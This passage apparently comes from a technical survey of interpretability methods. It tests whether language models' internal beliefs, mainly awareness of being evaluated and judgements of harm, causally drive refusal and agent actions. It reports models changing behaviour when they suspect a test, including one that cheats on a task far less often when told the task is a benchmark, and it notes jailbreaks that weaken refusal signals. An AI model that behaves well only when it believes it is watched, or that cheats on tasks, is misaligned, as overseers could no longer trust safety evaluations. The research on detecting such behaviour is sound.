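Either kind of compensation can hide a belief's influence on a decision. One remedy is to hold later components at their values from the unedited run, which measures how much the edited component contributed in that run. In the refusal score example, the gap then falls by the full 2.0. Another remedy is to remove the component and its suspected backup together, which tests whether the decision depends on the belief in any of its copies. With a perfect backup, changing one copy wouldn't change the decision, so by definition that copy isn't upstream of the decision, but the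 belief as a whole is.

### Activations that never occur naturally

A patch can also create a combination of activations that the model never produces by itself. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching coordinates will eventually produce such a point for almost any shape. They also found that three common methods, including DAS, produced unnatural activations in real models. Amplifying features can add to the problem, and they point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some features by up to 15.

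Setting an activation to zero can be a larger change than it seems. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. The midpoint is 5, so the value for false statements is 1 below it, while zero is 5 below it. Setting the neuron to zero therefore sends a signal for "false" five times stronger than the natural one (λ = −5 on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use), though a researcher may think it removes the neuron's information about truth.

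Grant and colleagues call an unnatural activation harmless if what is unusual about it doesn't affect the later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model never normally uses. In the pernicious case, patching in a belief might lead to a refusal even if the model's normal refusals don't depend on that belief.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect such cases. They added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any of the ordinary test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which patches had depended on them.

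Measuring how far patched activations were from natural ones didn't identify the patches that had succeeded through a hidden pathway. On a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures had AUCs of 0.21–0.46 for identifying them. These patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the ones that succeeded in the normal way, possibly because a hidden pathway lets a small change alter the decision.

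A test later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron back into its range from natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. The AUC was 0.82–1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. It fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

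When the test was applied to models without added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful patches with standard methods relied on neurons outside their normal range. That is encouraging, but the test had caught at most 2.6% of the cases where only the combination of neuron values was unusual, so it would miss nearly all such cases in these models too.

### The subspace illusion

Searching for a direction can produce a misleading result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how with a tiny network. Given an input x, the network sets three hidden units to h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

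Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The patch used the difference between the two runs in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then describes John giving milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. It uses information about which name came first to do this. The researchers trained one direction to carry this information in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that the next set of weights ignores. The table shows what share of the score gap between the two names each patch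 removed. A share above 100% means the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| Where the direction is | Whole direction | After removing the ignored part | All activations at that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect, and patching the whole layer didn't change the answer in the intended way. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction was an illusion and the one in the residual stream was real. They recommend both checks for anyone who finds a direction by training.

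Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the first check can reject a correct direction. They apply it to the tiny network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without the ignored part, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

That number depends on keeping the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. If we rescale that part to length 1, as the formula for patching a direction requires, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the check. But the illusory direction passes too, because the network has a single output and both directions have the same remaining part. So the check can't distinguish the third unit from the illusory direction in this example, although it can in a layer with many outputs.

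Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patches in MLP layers changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. In their own work on another model, the figure was about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the score gap is a better measure than how often the answer changes, because several components often contribute to an answer, and three components with an effect this large would reliably change it.

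Liu and Chen's experiments support part of each position. When they trained DAS on models with added pathways, it found those pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, 81–100% of its successes depended on pathways that pushed neurons out of their normal range. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. In models without added pathways, ordinary DAS showed almost no sign of the problem. It appeared mainly in Qwen2.5-7B when they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, where about 30% of the successes on a grammar task relied on neurons outside their normal range.

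In the two-way test, a high success rate is therefore not enough to support a trained belief direction. A direction taken from the difference between prompts with and without a test cue is less likely to work through a hidden pathway, because the researcher hasn't chosen it for its effect on the output.

### Where an edit works and where the model keeps the information

Changing a model's belief by editing a layer does not prove that the model keeps the belief there. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose an MLP layer and then changed its weights to insert a new fact. On one benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary retraining did almost as well at 99.6%, so the edit's success is weak evidence that the tracing had found the right layer.

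Hase and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of edit can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues, who recount this finding, explain the mismatch by showing that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to a small change in the weights. Such a change can activate a dormant pathway that produces the new answer, whether or not the layer stored the old one.

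Suppose that steering a model toward the belief "this is a test" at layer 20 makes it refuse. This shows that a researcher can influence refusal at layer 20, but the model may normally form the belief elsewhere, or refuse for another reason. To locate the belief that the model uses, the researcher should also remove it at layer 20 in runs where the model refuses without steering, and check whether the refusals stop.

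### When a flexible method can fit any diagram

Interchange interventions need a map from activations to the variables in a causal diagram. In the simplest case, the map is a single direction. A more flexible map can find variables that the network encodes in complicated ways. But according to Liu and Chen, Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. Grant and colleagues add that the result depends on several assumptions, including that the map is nonlinear.

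With a map like that, one researcher could find support for a diagram where the belief causes the decision, and another could find equally good support for the reverse. The map would be doing some of the computation that they attribute to the network, just as a complex probe can compute an answer that the model hasn't computed.

A researcher can guard against this by fitting both diagrams with the same simple kind of map and comparing them on new prompts. If "belief causes decision" predicts 90% of the patched outputs and the reverse predicts 60%, the results favour the first. If both predict 90%, the results don't favour either. The researcher can also repeat the fit on an untrained network, which has learned neither the belief nor the decision, so a high score there would have to come from the map.

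## Does changing a belief change behaviour through the belief itself?

Steering and patching show the effect of a belief only if the edit changes nothing else that affects the behaviour. Researchers have examined this problem most closely for evaluation awareness and refusal, partly because developers depend on safety tests to decide whether to release a model.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. That leaves too few other runs for testers to rely on, so they have to find out how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

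Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 don't settle this question. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic reported internal signs of test awareness that a judge model could connect to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for the model. Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was, or whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

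In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and, as with other cues in the prompt, they don't show whether the line changed behaviour through a belief about being tested.

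### When a direction contains more than the belief

Researchers often get a direction for "this is a test" by subtracting a model's average activations on prompts such as "You are talking to a real user:" from its average activations on prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The result contains everything that differs between the two averages. If the model is more likely to refuse when it reads about evaluators, the direction also contains some of that tendency, and steering will add it along with the belief.

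*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a refusal direction in chat models. Feng and colleagues cite later work in which steering vectors for quite different properties changed how often models complied with harmful requests, because the vectors overlapped with a refusal direction.

Suppose a model refuses 10% of a set of requests, and steering it towards the belief "this is a test" raises that to 90%. The steering vector has one part that changes that belief and another that pushes directly towards refusal. The researcher can hold either part at its unsteered value at the layer where they steer, and let the rest of the network run normally.

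| What the researcher holds at its unsteered value | Refusal rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The belief part | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The refusal part | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Both parts | 0.1 | 0 |

Here 0.2 of the increase passes through the belief and 0.6 bypasses it. A researcher who saw only the first row would think the belief's effect was four times as large as it is. A developer who subtracted the same vector to see how the model behaves after release could conclude that the model is much less safe than it is.

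The researcher should hold the refusal part fixed only at the layer where they steer. If the belief causes refusal, it does so by changing the refusal part in later layers, so holding it fixed there too would block the effect they want to measure.

As with direct and indirect effects, the two increases don't have to add up to the total. If the belief part raised refusals by 0.5 on its own but by only 0.2 when added to the refusal part, the researcher would need to report both numbers.

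If steering along a random direction, the usual control, has no effect, the researcher can rule out general damage to the model, but not a direct push towards refusal. In a model whose activations contain 5,120 numbers, Feng and colleagues expect a random direction to have an absolute cosine of only about 0.011 with any fixed direction, so steering along it barely changes the activations along the refusal direction.

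Removing the overlap with one refusal direction may not be enough either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts differed geometrically but had broadly similar effects when used for steering. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites an earlier finding that directions at right angles to each other can still interact when a researcher intervenes on them.

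### Neurons linked to remarks about tests

Feng and colleagues worked with individual neurons instead of a steering direction. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP layer. It adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is the neuron's activation, which varies from token to token, and w is a vector fixed during training. They can therefore calculate how much any neuron adds along a refusal direction.

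Their main model was QwQ-32B, which has about 1.77 million such neurons. They ran it five times on 176 harmful tasks from a benchmark called AgentHarm and had GPT-5-mini find the places where the reasoning suggested that the request might be a test. For every neuron, they compared the sentences containing these remarks with the rest of the same chains of thought:

d = (mean activation in the remarks − mean activation elsewhere) / standard deviation.

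A neuron that averages 3 in the remarks and 1 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 2, has a d of 1. The researchers ranked the neurons by the absolute value of d and selected the top 1,000 to 30,000. Only 3 of the 147 sentences they used contained explicit refusal wording, so the ranking wasn't simply detecting refusals. It may still have picked up neurons that respond to other things that tend to accompany talk of tests.

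They then fixed each selected neuron at its average value in the text outside the remarks. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons from the same layers, excluding the 50,000 that ranked highest. They repeated the experiment on three training checkpoints of OLMo 3, selecting neurons separately for each. Before the edit, 12.6% to 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 selected neurons reduced this to at most 1.4%, while fixing random neurons had little effect. Scores on science, mathematics and instruction-following questions did not fall much.

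This shows that the neurons help produce the remarks. But a model might stop mentioning tests and still represent its situation as a test. To check for this, Feng and colleagues built a probe from a task in which QwQ-32B must say whether a text comes from testing or deployment. The probe's direction is the average difference between the model's activations when the researchers supplied the answer "Testing" and when they supplied "Deployment".

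The researchers applied the probe to 262 passages in which the model had mentioned a test, keeping the text identical with and without the edit. Holding 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 4.09, compared with 0.48 for random neurons, so the edit changed something internal as well as the text. On the prompts alone, before any reasoning, the score fell by 1.98 with the selected neurons and 1.07 with random ones. More than half of that effect could therefore come from disturbing so many neurons at once, regardless of which ones.

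The probe had an AUC of 0.814 on 120 texts that the researchers had not used to build it, so it ranked almost one in five pairs of test and deployment texts wrongly. The researchers also chose the probe's layer by its score on those same texts, so 0.814 is probably slightly too high. The probe's output responds to things besides test awareness, and a fall in it may reflect a change in any of them. Some test awareness may also lie along directions that the probe doesn't measure, so it could remain after the edit without the probe detecting it. The researchers validated the probe on how the model classifies other texts, which may differ from how the model represents its own situation.

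### Three routes to refusal

Holding the selected neurons also made QwQ-32B refuse less often. Feng and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might refuse less because its reasoning no longer mentions a test, or because its unstated awareness of being tested weakens. Or the neurons might contribute directly to refusal, and holding them removes that contribution.

To isolate the direct contribution, they repeated the edit but restored the part of the neurons' output that lies along the refusal direction. The model still rarely mentioned tests, but it refused more often. In one AgentHarm task that involved posting hateful comments, it refused because the posts would promote hatred, without suggesting the request was a test.

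On SorryBench, a set of 440 potentially unsafe requests, holding 10,000 neurons reduced refusals from 59.7% to 54.0%. Restoring the refusal component raised them to 57.3%, so that component accounted for about 3.3 points of the 5.7-point fall. The researchers divided the remaining 2.4 points according to whether the model had mentioned a test in the original run. The table gives the share of the fall they assigned to each route, with 95% intervals in brackets.

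| Neurons held | Fall in refusals | Stated awareness | Refusal component | Unstated awareness and other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 51% (0 to 97) | 39% (−7 to 87) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 57% (35 to 83) | 39% (16 to 62) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 48% (31 to 64) | 47% (32 to 63) |

The share for stated awareness is small partly because the model mentioned a test in only 108 of the 1,320 original runs (8%). Removing such remarks could matter more in a model that makes them in most runs.

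Working out the same numbers per run removes this problem. With the refusal component preserved, refusals fell by 3 to 6 points in the runs that had mentioned a test and by 1 to 5 points in those that had not. The figures are rough, but they suggest that the remark made little difference even where it appeared.

That is surprising given how strongly the remarks predict refusal. The runs that mentioned a test ended in refusal 93.5% of the time, versus 56.5% for a comparison set that didn't. Most of this 37-point gap must come from something other than the remark, such as differences in which requests prompt it. Those differences also accounted for part of the gap in Zhuang and Aranguri's data.

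In other QwQ-32B results too, refusals and remarks about being tested did not change together. In runs that mentioned no test with or without the edit, holding 30,000 neurons still reduced refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random neurons reduced them only to 54.5%. On AgentHarm, holding 1,000 neurons removed many of the remarks but left refusals almost unchanged. Ordinary steering away from "this is a test" reduced refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%, but the share of runs with a remark fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, which was not statistically significant. We would expect this if the steering direction contained a refusal component.

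One experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers kept the reasoning up to the end of the first remark about a test and held the neurons fixed only while the model wrote the rest. The refusal rate fell by at most 2.2 percentage points from 95.6%. The written remark may have kept the model refusing, the model may already have decided, or it may refuse these requests in almost any case.

### What activates the neurons?

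Here the model's own neurons write the refusal component. If a neuron becomes active because the model has detected a test, and its output then pushes towards refusal, the belief is causing the refusal through that neuron. Restoring the refusal component would hide the effect that the researcher is looking for. The result therefore doesn't show that about half of the effect bypasses the belief. That conclusion would be right if a researcher had added the component from outside, as in the steering example.

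Alternatively, the neurons may become active because the request looks suspicious, which could make the model more likely both to mention a test and to refuse. The belief would then have no influence on refusal. Feng and colleagues controlled the neurons' output but not what activated them, so their results fit either account. A researcher could add a test cue to randomly chosen prompts and measure whether it increases the neurons' output along the refusal direction. If that output changes with how harmful the request is but not with the cue, the second account is more likely.

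The 39–47% in the last column is also hard to attribute. Feng and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on the effect of unstated awareness, since it includes the effects of every other internal change. Some of it may come from refusal along other directions, which the researchers did not preserve. When they used a direction from a single layer throughout the network, the refusal component's share was 35% and 55%, so the split depends on the choice of direction. It may also depend on the order of the steps, as in the steering example, because they measured the refusal component's effect only with the rest of the edit in place.

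Only 111 of the 30,000 neurons were strongly aligned with the refusal direction, though that is about four times as many as in random sets. Some of the aligned neurons pushed towards refusal and others away from it. The evidence therefore doesn't support describing most of the 30,000 as neurons for both test awareness and refusal.

### Representing, mentioning and acting on a test

Two wider studies of open models suggest that evaluation awareness isn't a single property that a researcher can turn up or down. In August 2026, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reported that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with AUCs above 0.7 at the best layer. The models seldom mentioned being tested. A judge model, GPT-5.4, scored each response from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation), and gave at least 93.9% of each model's responses a 0.

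The probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted the judge's score. The correlation stayed below 0.19 for every model and layer. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a share p of responses mentions a test, even a probe that ranked all of those above all the others would reach a rank correlation of only about

√(3p(1 − p)).

That is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of responses scored above 0, and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where 0.17% did. But in four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was also lower than the best one from random directions, so the link does seem weak.

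Steering along the probe's direction could still make a model mention a test. It raised the average judge score by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-8B the effect was concentrated in a narrow band of layers. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and sometimes returned nothing. At full strength, the added vector had the same length as a typical activation, so these results may be weak evidence about what normally leads a model to make such remarks.

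What a model writes about tests can also change during training while the direction stays almost the same. In both sizes of Olmo3, the test directions from the three later stages of training had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The share of Olmo3-32B's responses with a score above 0 rose from 3.8% to 6.1% in the last of those stages. Feng and colleagues also found that Olmo3's responses mentioned tests much more often after its final stage, which used reinforcement learning.

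The other study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026), covered 37 models and compared six measures. These included how well a model could identify test transcripts, how well a probe could identify them from the model's activations, and how much the framing of a harmful request changed the model's response. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated across models. Models that were better at identifying tests changed their behaviour less when the researchers reframed a request.

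Activations could also carry information that a model's answers did not show. Gemma2-9B-Instruct distinguished tests from deployment with 57.5% accuracy on the original prompts and 33.8% on rewritten ones. A probe trained on activations from the original prompts still had an AUC of at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones.

The effects on safety are hard to explain by a single belief about being tested. Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess the response, and average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. When they instead told the models that the situation was real, compliance fell to 12.2%. If models became more cautious because they believed they were being tested, these two statements should have had opposite effects. Perhaps both made models more cautious by suggesting that the response would have consequences.

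In a separate experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, describing a task as hypothetical raised how often the reasoning contained signs of test awareness from 1.7% to 3.9%, while outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%. In Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, by contrast, remarks about tests were associated with more refusals.

Steering gave inconsistent results too. In three models, steering one layer changed the AUC for identifying tests by at most 0.017. Steering three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced this AUC by up to 0.123 and changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. The model became safer when steered towards "deployment" and less safe when steered towards "evaluation". By contrast, QwQ-32B refused less when Feng and colleagues steered it towards deployment.

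Random vectors had none of these effects on the Llama model, and Nayan and colleagues conclude that the representation they steered mediates the behaviour. The difference in sign between the two models is a reason to doubt this. The belief might have opposite effects in the two models, or the steered directions might also contain a refusal component that points towards refusal in one model and away from it in the other. Random vectors can't distinguish these explanations, but holding the refusal component fixed in both models would help.

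### Separating harmfulness from refusal

A request's apparent harmfulness could cause both test awareness and refusal, since a blatantly harmful request is something to refuse and something a tester might write. The model's judgement of that harmfulness is also a belief, and researchers have tried to separate it from the decision to refuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. To tell harmfulness from refusal, they looked at harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

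Activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those for refused harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. The activations therefore grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model refused at the second. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

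Finding a representation of harmfulness earlier in the text doesn't show that it leads to refusal. Steering doesn't show this directly either, because adding the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two directions should produce different words. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that represents the request as harmful should answer "Certainly", while a push towards refusal wording should produce "No".

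| Request | Answer without steering | After steering harmfulness | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness result is strong evidence that this direction affects the model's judgement of harm. Any overlap with the refusal direction would have pushed the answer about the cake towards "No", but the answer changed to "Certainly".

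Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction produces refusals without reversing the judgement of harm. If so, the two-way test places harmfulness upstream of refusal, because changing the belief changes the decision but not the reverse. The evidence that changing the decision doesn't change the belief is the weaker part. The answer for the bomb shows that the refusal direction can produce "No" even when the correct answer is "Certainly". For the cake, it might have made the request seem more harmful while also pushing harder towards "No", which would hide the change. Neutral answers such as A and B would remove most of that push.

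The first half also has a gap. The question about harm shows that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement, but it doesn't show that this judgement causes the refusals the direction produces in ordinary conversation. Because the harmfulness and refusal directions overlap slightly, the researcher could hold the refusal component fixed at the steered layer, as in the steering example, and count the refusals that remain.

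The word "refusal" is also ambiguous. A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post objected that a model answering "No" to a question about harm hasn't refused anything. The researchers replied that the direction seems to draw out words associated with refusal, and that it is an open question whether models represent the broader idea of declining to answer. If a refusal direction mostly controls wording, preserving it in the neuron experiment may preserve only part of the decision.

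Another doubt is that a prompt's score along the harmfulness direction may partly reflect how the instruction ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the instruction's last token explained how strongly a prompt scored along such a direction.

Even if representing a request as harmful helps cause refusal, it doesn't guarantee refusal. For some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. A monitor that uses the harmfulness signal can therefore catch requests that the model fails to refuse. On harmful requests disguised by persuasion, a monitor built from Qwen2's harmfulness representation was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe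 content. *HARC* (2026), which also reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, describes a training method that links them, so that a model that represents a request as harmful is more likely to refuse it.

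## Do an agent's beliefs about its surroundings drive its actions?

It is hard to say how a model ought to respond if it believes someone is testing it, so experiments on evaluation awareness can't easily show whether a response fits the belief. Games and mazes are simpler because the researcher knows the true state, such as whether a wall blocks the way, and can work out the best action for any belief about it.

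An agent here is a language model that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. If it walks into a wall, it may have a wrong belief about where the wall is. It may instead have a correct belief but prefer something other than the goal, or its beliefs and preferences may have little influence on what it does.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS 20B in a grid world, a maze drawn in text. When the maze had a key but no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. The model may have represented the positions of the key and the goal correctly and still favoured the key, so a mistaken move isn't enough to show a wrong belief.

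### Measuring the gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures belief, preference and action separately, using the same model and a similar maze. A locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent has to fetch a key first. At each step, the model's input includes the whole 9 × 9 grid and whether the agent holds the key, but not its earlier moves. The model writes some reasoning and then moves left, right, up or down.

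To estimate beliefs, they trained probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They applied the probes to the last three tokens of the prompt and the last three of the reasoning, which gave a probability for every possible state of the maze. To estimate preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the values that best explain an agent's choices. If the model usually moves to a particular square when it has other options, that square gets a high value.

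The belief-action gap is then

gap = expected value of the best single action − expected value of the action taken,

where both expectations use the probabilities in the decoded belief.

Suppose the probes give a 75% chance that the agent is in square S and a 25% chance that it is in square T. Moving up leads to a square worth 8 if the agent is in S and 0 if it is in T. Moving right leads to a square worth 2 from S and 6 from T. The expected value is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6 for moving up and 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 for moving right. If the agent moves right, the gap between the best expected value and that of its chosen move is 3. If it moves up, the gap is 0 even if it is really in T, because moving up is the best choice given the probes' probabilities.

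An agent that knew its square would move up from S and right from T, and average 7.5. The extra 1.5 is the value of perfect information, and a model that misses it fails only because it doesn't know where it is. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) makes the same distinction by comparing agents with an ideal decision-maker that has only the agents' information.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. But the decoded belief became less precise after reasoning. In maze states not used for training, the position probe identified the correct square 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without producing a sharper estimate of the state.

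However, a less precise belief can shrink the gap by itself. If the probes in the example gave each square 50%, both moves would have an expected value of 4. The gap for moving right would fall from 3 to 0 even though the model made the same move, and the value of perfect information would rise from 1.5 to 3. Similarly, in the real results, the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314 as the gap fell. In states left out of the probes' training, the sum of the two fell only slightly, from 0.700 to 0.670.

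The inferred values are also rough. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, with four moves to choose from. A move may seem inconsistent with the model's preferences only because the estimate of those preferences is wrong.

The model may still be tracking its position even if the last few tokens of its reasoning don't encode it, because the maze is still in the prompt and the model can attend to it there. Arghal and colleagues found that activations before the reasoning contained more information about the wider layout, while those after it contained more about the next move.

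In three cases the model walked into a wall, although in a separate run it had correctly answered that the way was blocked. It may have worked this out only because the researchers asked, so these cases don't establish that the model held a belief that failed to affect its action.

### When the preferred move changes

Okcu and colleagues forced the model to choose a move at up to 80 points in each chain of thought. The chosen move changed six times on average, and the last change came at a median of 49% of the way through the text.

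If changes in belief caused these switches, the two should often occur together. For 46 decisions, the researchers asked the model six questions after each sentence: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, and at least one of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

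But these questions don't cover the beliefs that are most likely to change. The maze stays the same while the model reasons, and the prompt contains the answers to all six questions. The model has to work out which route leads to the key or the door. It could correct a mistake about the route, and so change its move, without changing its answer about any neighbouring wall.

The answers did contain some information about the coming choice. The researchers used the model's confidence and its progress through the text to try to predict when it was about to switch from a best move to a worse one. Adding the answers raised the prediction score from 0.273 to 0.334, where guessing scores 0.066.

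### Changing the text and changing the activations

To test what controls the move, Okcu and colleagues first changed the text. They paired the prompt from one decision with the opening part of the reasoning from another decision, which had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the other decision's reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the text, and gave the prompt's original move 0.13 to 0.17.

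The transplanted text usually describes a different position in the maze, so it may have changed the model's move by changing its belief about its surroundings. But later parts of the text often also name a move, and the model may simply have followed that instruction. The shortest transplants should help separate these explanations, because they contained only the first tenth of the reasoning, and most chains of thought did not discuss a particular move until later.

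Their effect was almost as large, which is odd because in ordinary runs the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning. The same text shouldn't make a move more likely when it follows the wrong prompt. Perhaps the decisions in this test were not typical. For example, many may have ended in a move to the right, which the model tends to favour from the start.

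Adding a single sentence could also change the model's preferred move. A claim that its second choice was correct changed the move in every case where the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases. Because the claim names a move, this experiment tests how far the model follows its own text, not what it believes about the maze.

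Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far and then forced the model to make a move.

| Edit | Moves changed to the intended one |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the intended move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Copy a few directions from a run that favoured the intended move | 0% |
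| Copy the whole 12-token state from such a run | 20.8% |

Copying the whole state changed the move in 25.0% of cases, and about five in six of those changes were to the intended move. If the copying had only disrupted the model, the changes would probably have been spread more evenly over the other moves.

Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use the information at these tokens even though steering failed. The median chain of thought had 1,480 tokens, so after an edit to the last 12, the model could still attend to the maze and to earlier sentences that favoured the original move. A transplanted text replaces all of those sentences and their activations at every layer.

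The researchers may also have chosen the wrong direction. They picked this site because a probe could read from it how strongly the model's probabilities favoured a single move, but the site may not encode which move the model favours. They also had no direction known to steer this model's moves, so they couldn't check that their method could produce an effect.

More importantly, these edits were all attempts to change the move directly, not a belief about the maze, so even a conclusive failure would be little evidence about whether the model's belief about its position affects where it goes. A more relevant experiment would change the encoded position early in the reasoning and check whether the model then chose a move that suits the new position.

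### Beliefs about an opponent

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) edited models' beliefs. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B play games in which the model has to infer something hidden. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and the prompt lists the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model can estimate from earlier rounds. The other games were a form of poker and The Chameleon, in which one player has to bluff about a secret word.

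The researchers trained linear probes to predict the hidden fact from the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model acted. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the model's answers to direct questions.

They then used the probe's weights as a steering direction, for example to make the model represent the opponent as more likely to play A. For comparison, they recorded how the model played when the opponent really had that strategy. In the A-or-B games, steering moved the model's action probabilities closer to that comparison in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For GPT-OSS 20B in poker, it did so in only about 50%. Steering in The Chameleon was also at chance, but there they steered with the model's own vectors for the secret words, which had predicted the hidden word poorly. They conclude that beliefs about the opponent influence actions,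 but only weakly.

One objection is that the probe may capture only part of the belief. If the model acts on a richer representation spread over many directions, steering along one of them will have a weak effect even if the full belief controls the action. Sobotka and colleagues reply that later layers can easily read whatever a linear probe can, which is the usual reason for keeping probes simple. If the representation that governs the action doesn't fully use that information, they count this as a belief-action gap too.

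Their main evidence for the gap comes from the A-or-B games and doesn't depend on steering. They calculated the best response to the strategy the probe had decoded. Playing that response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy.

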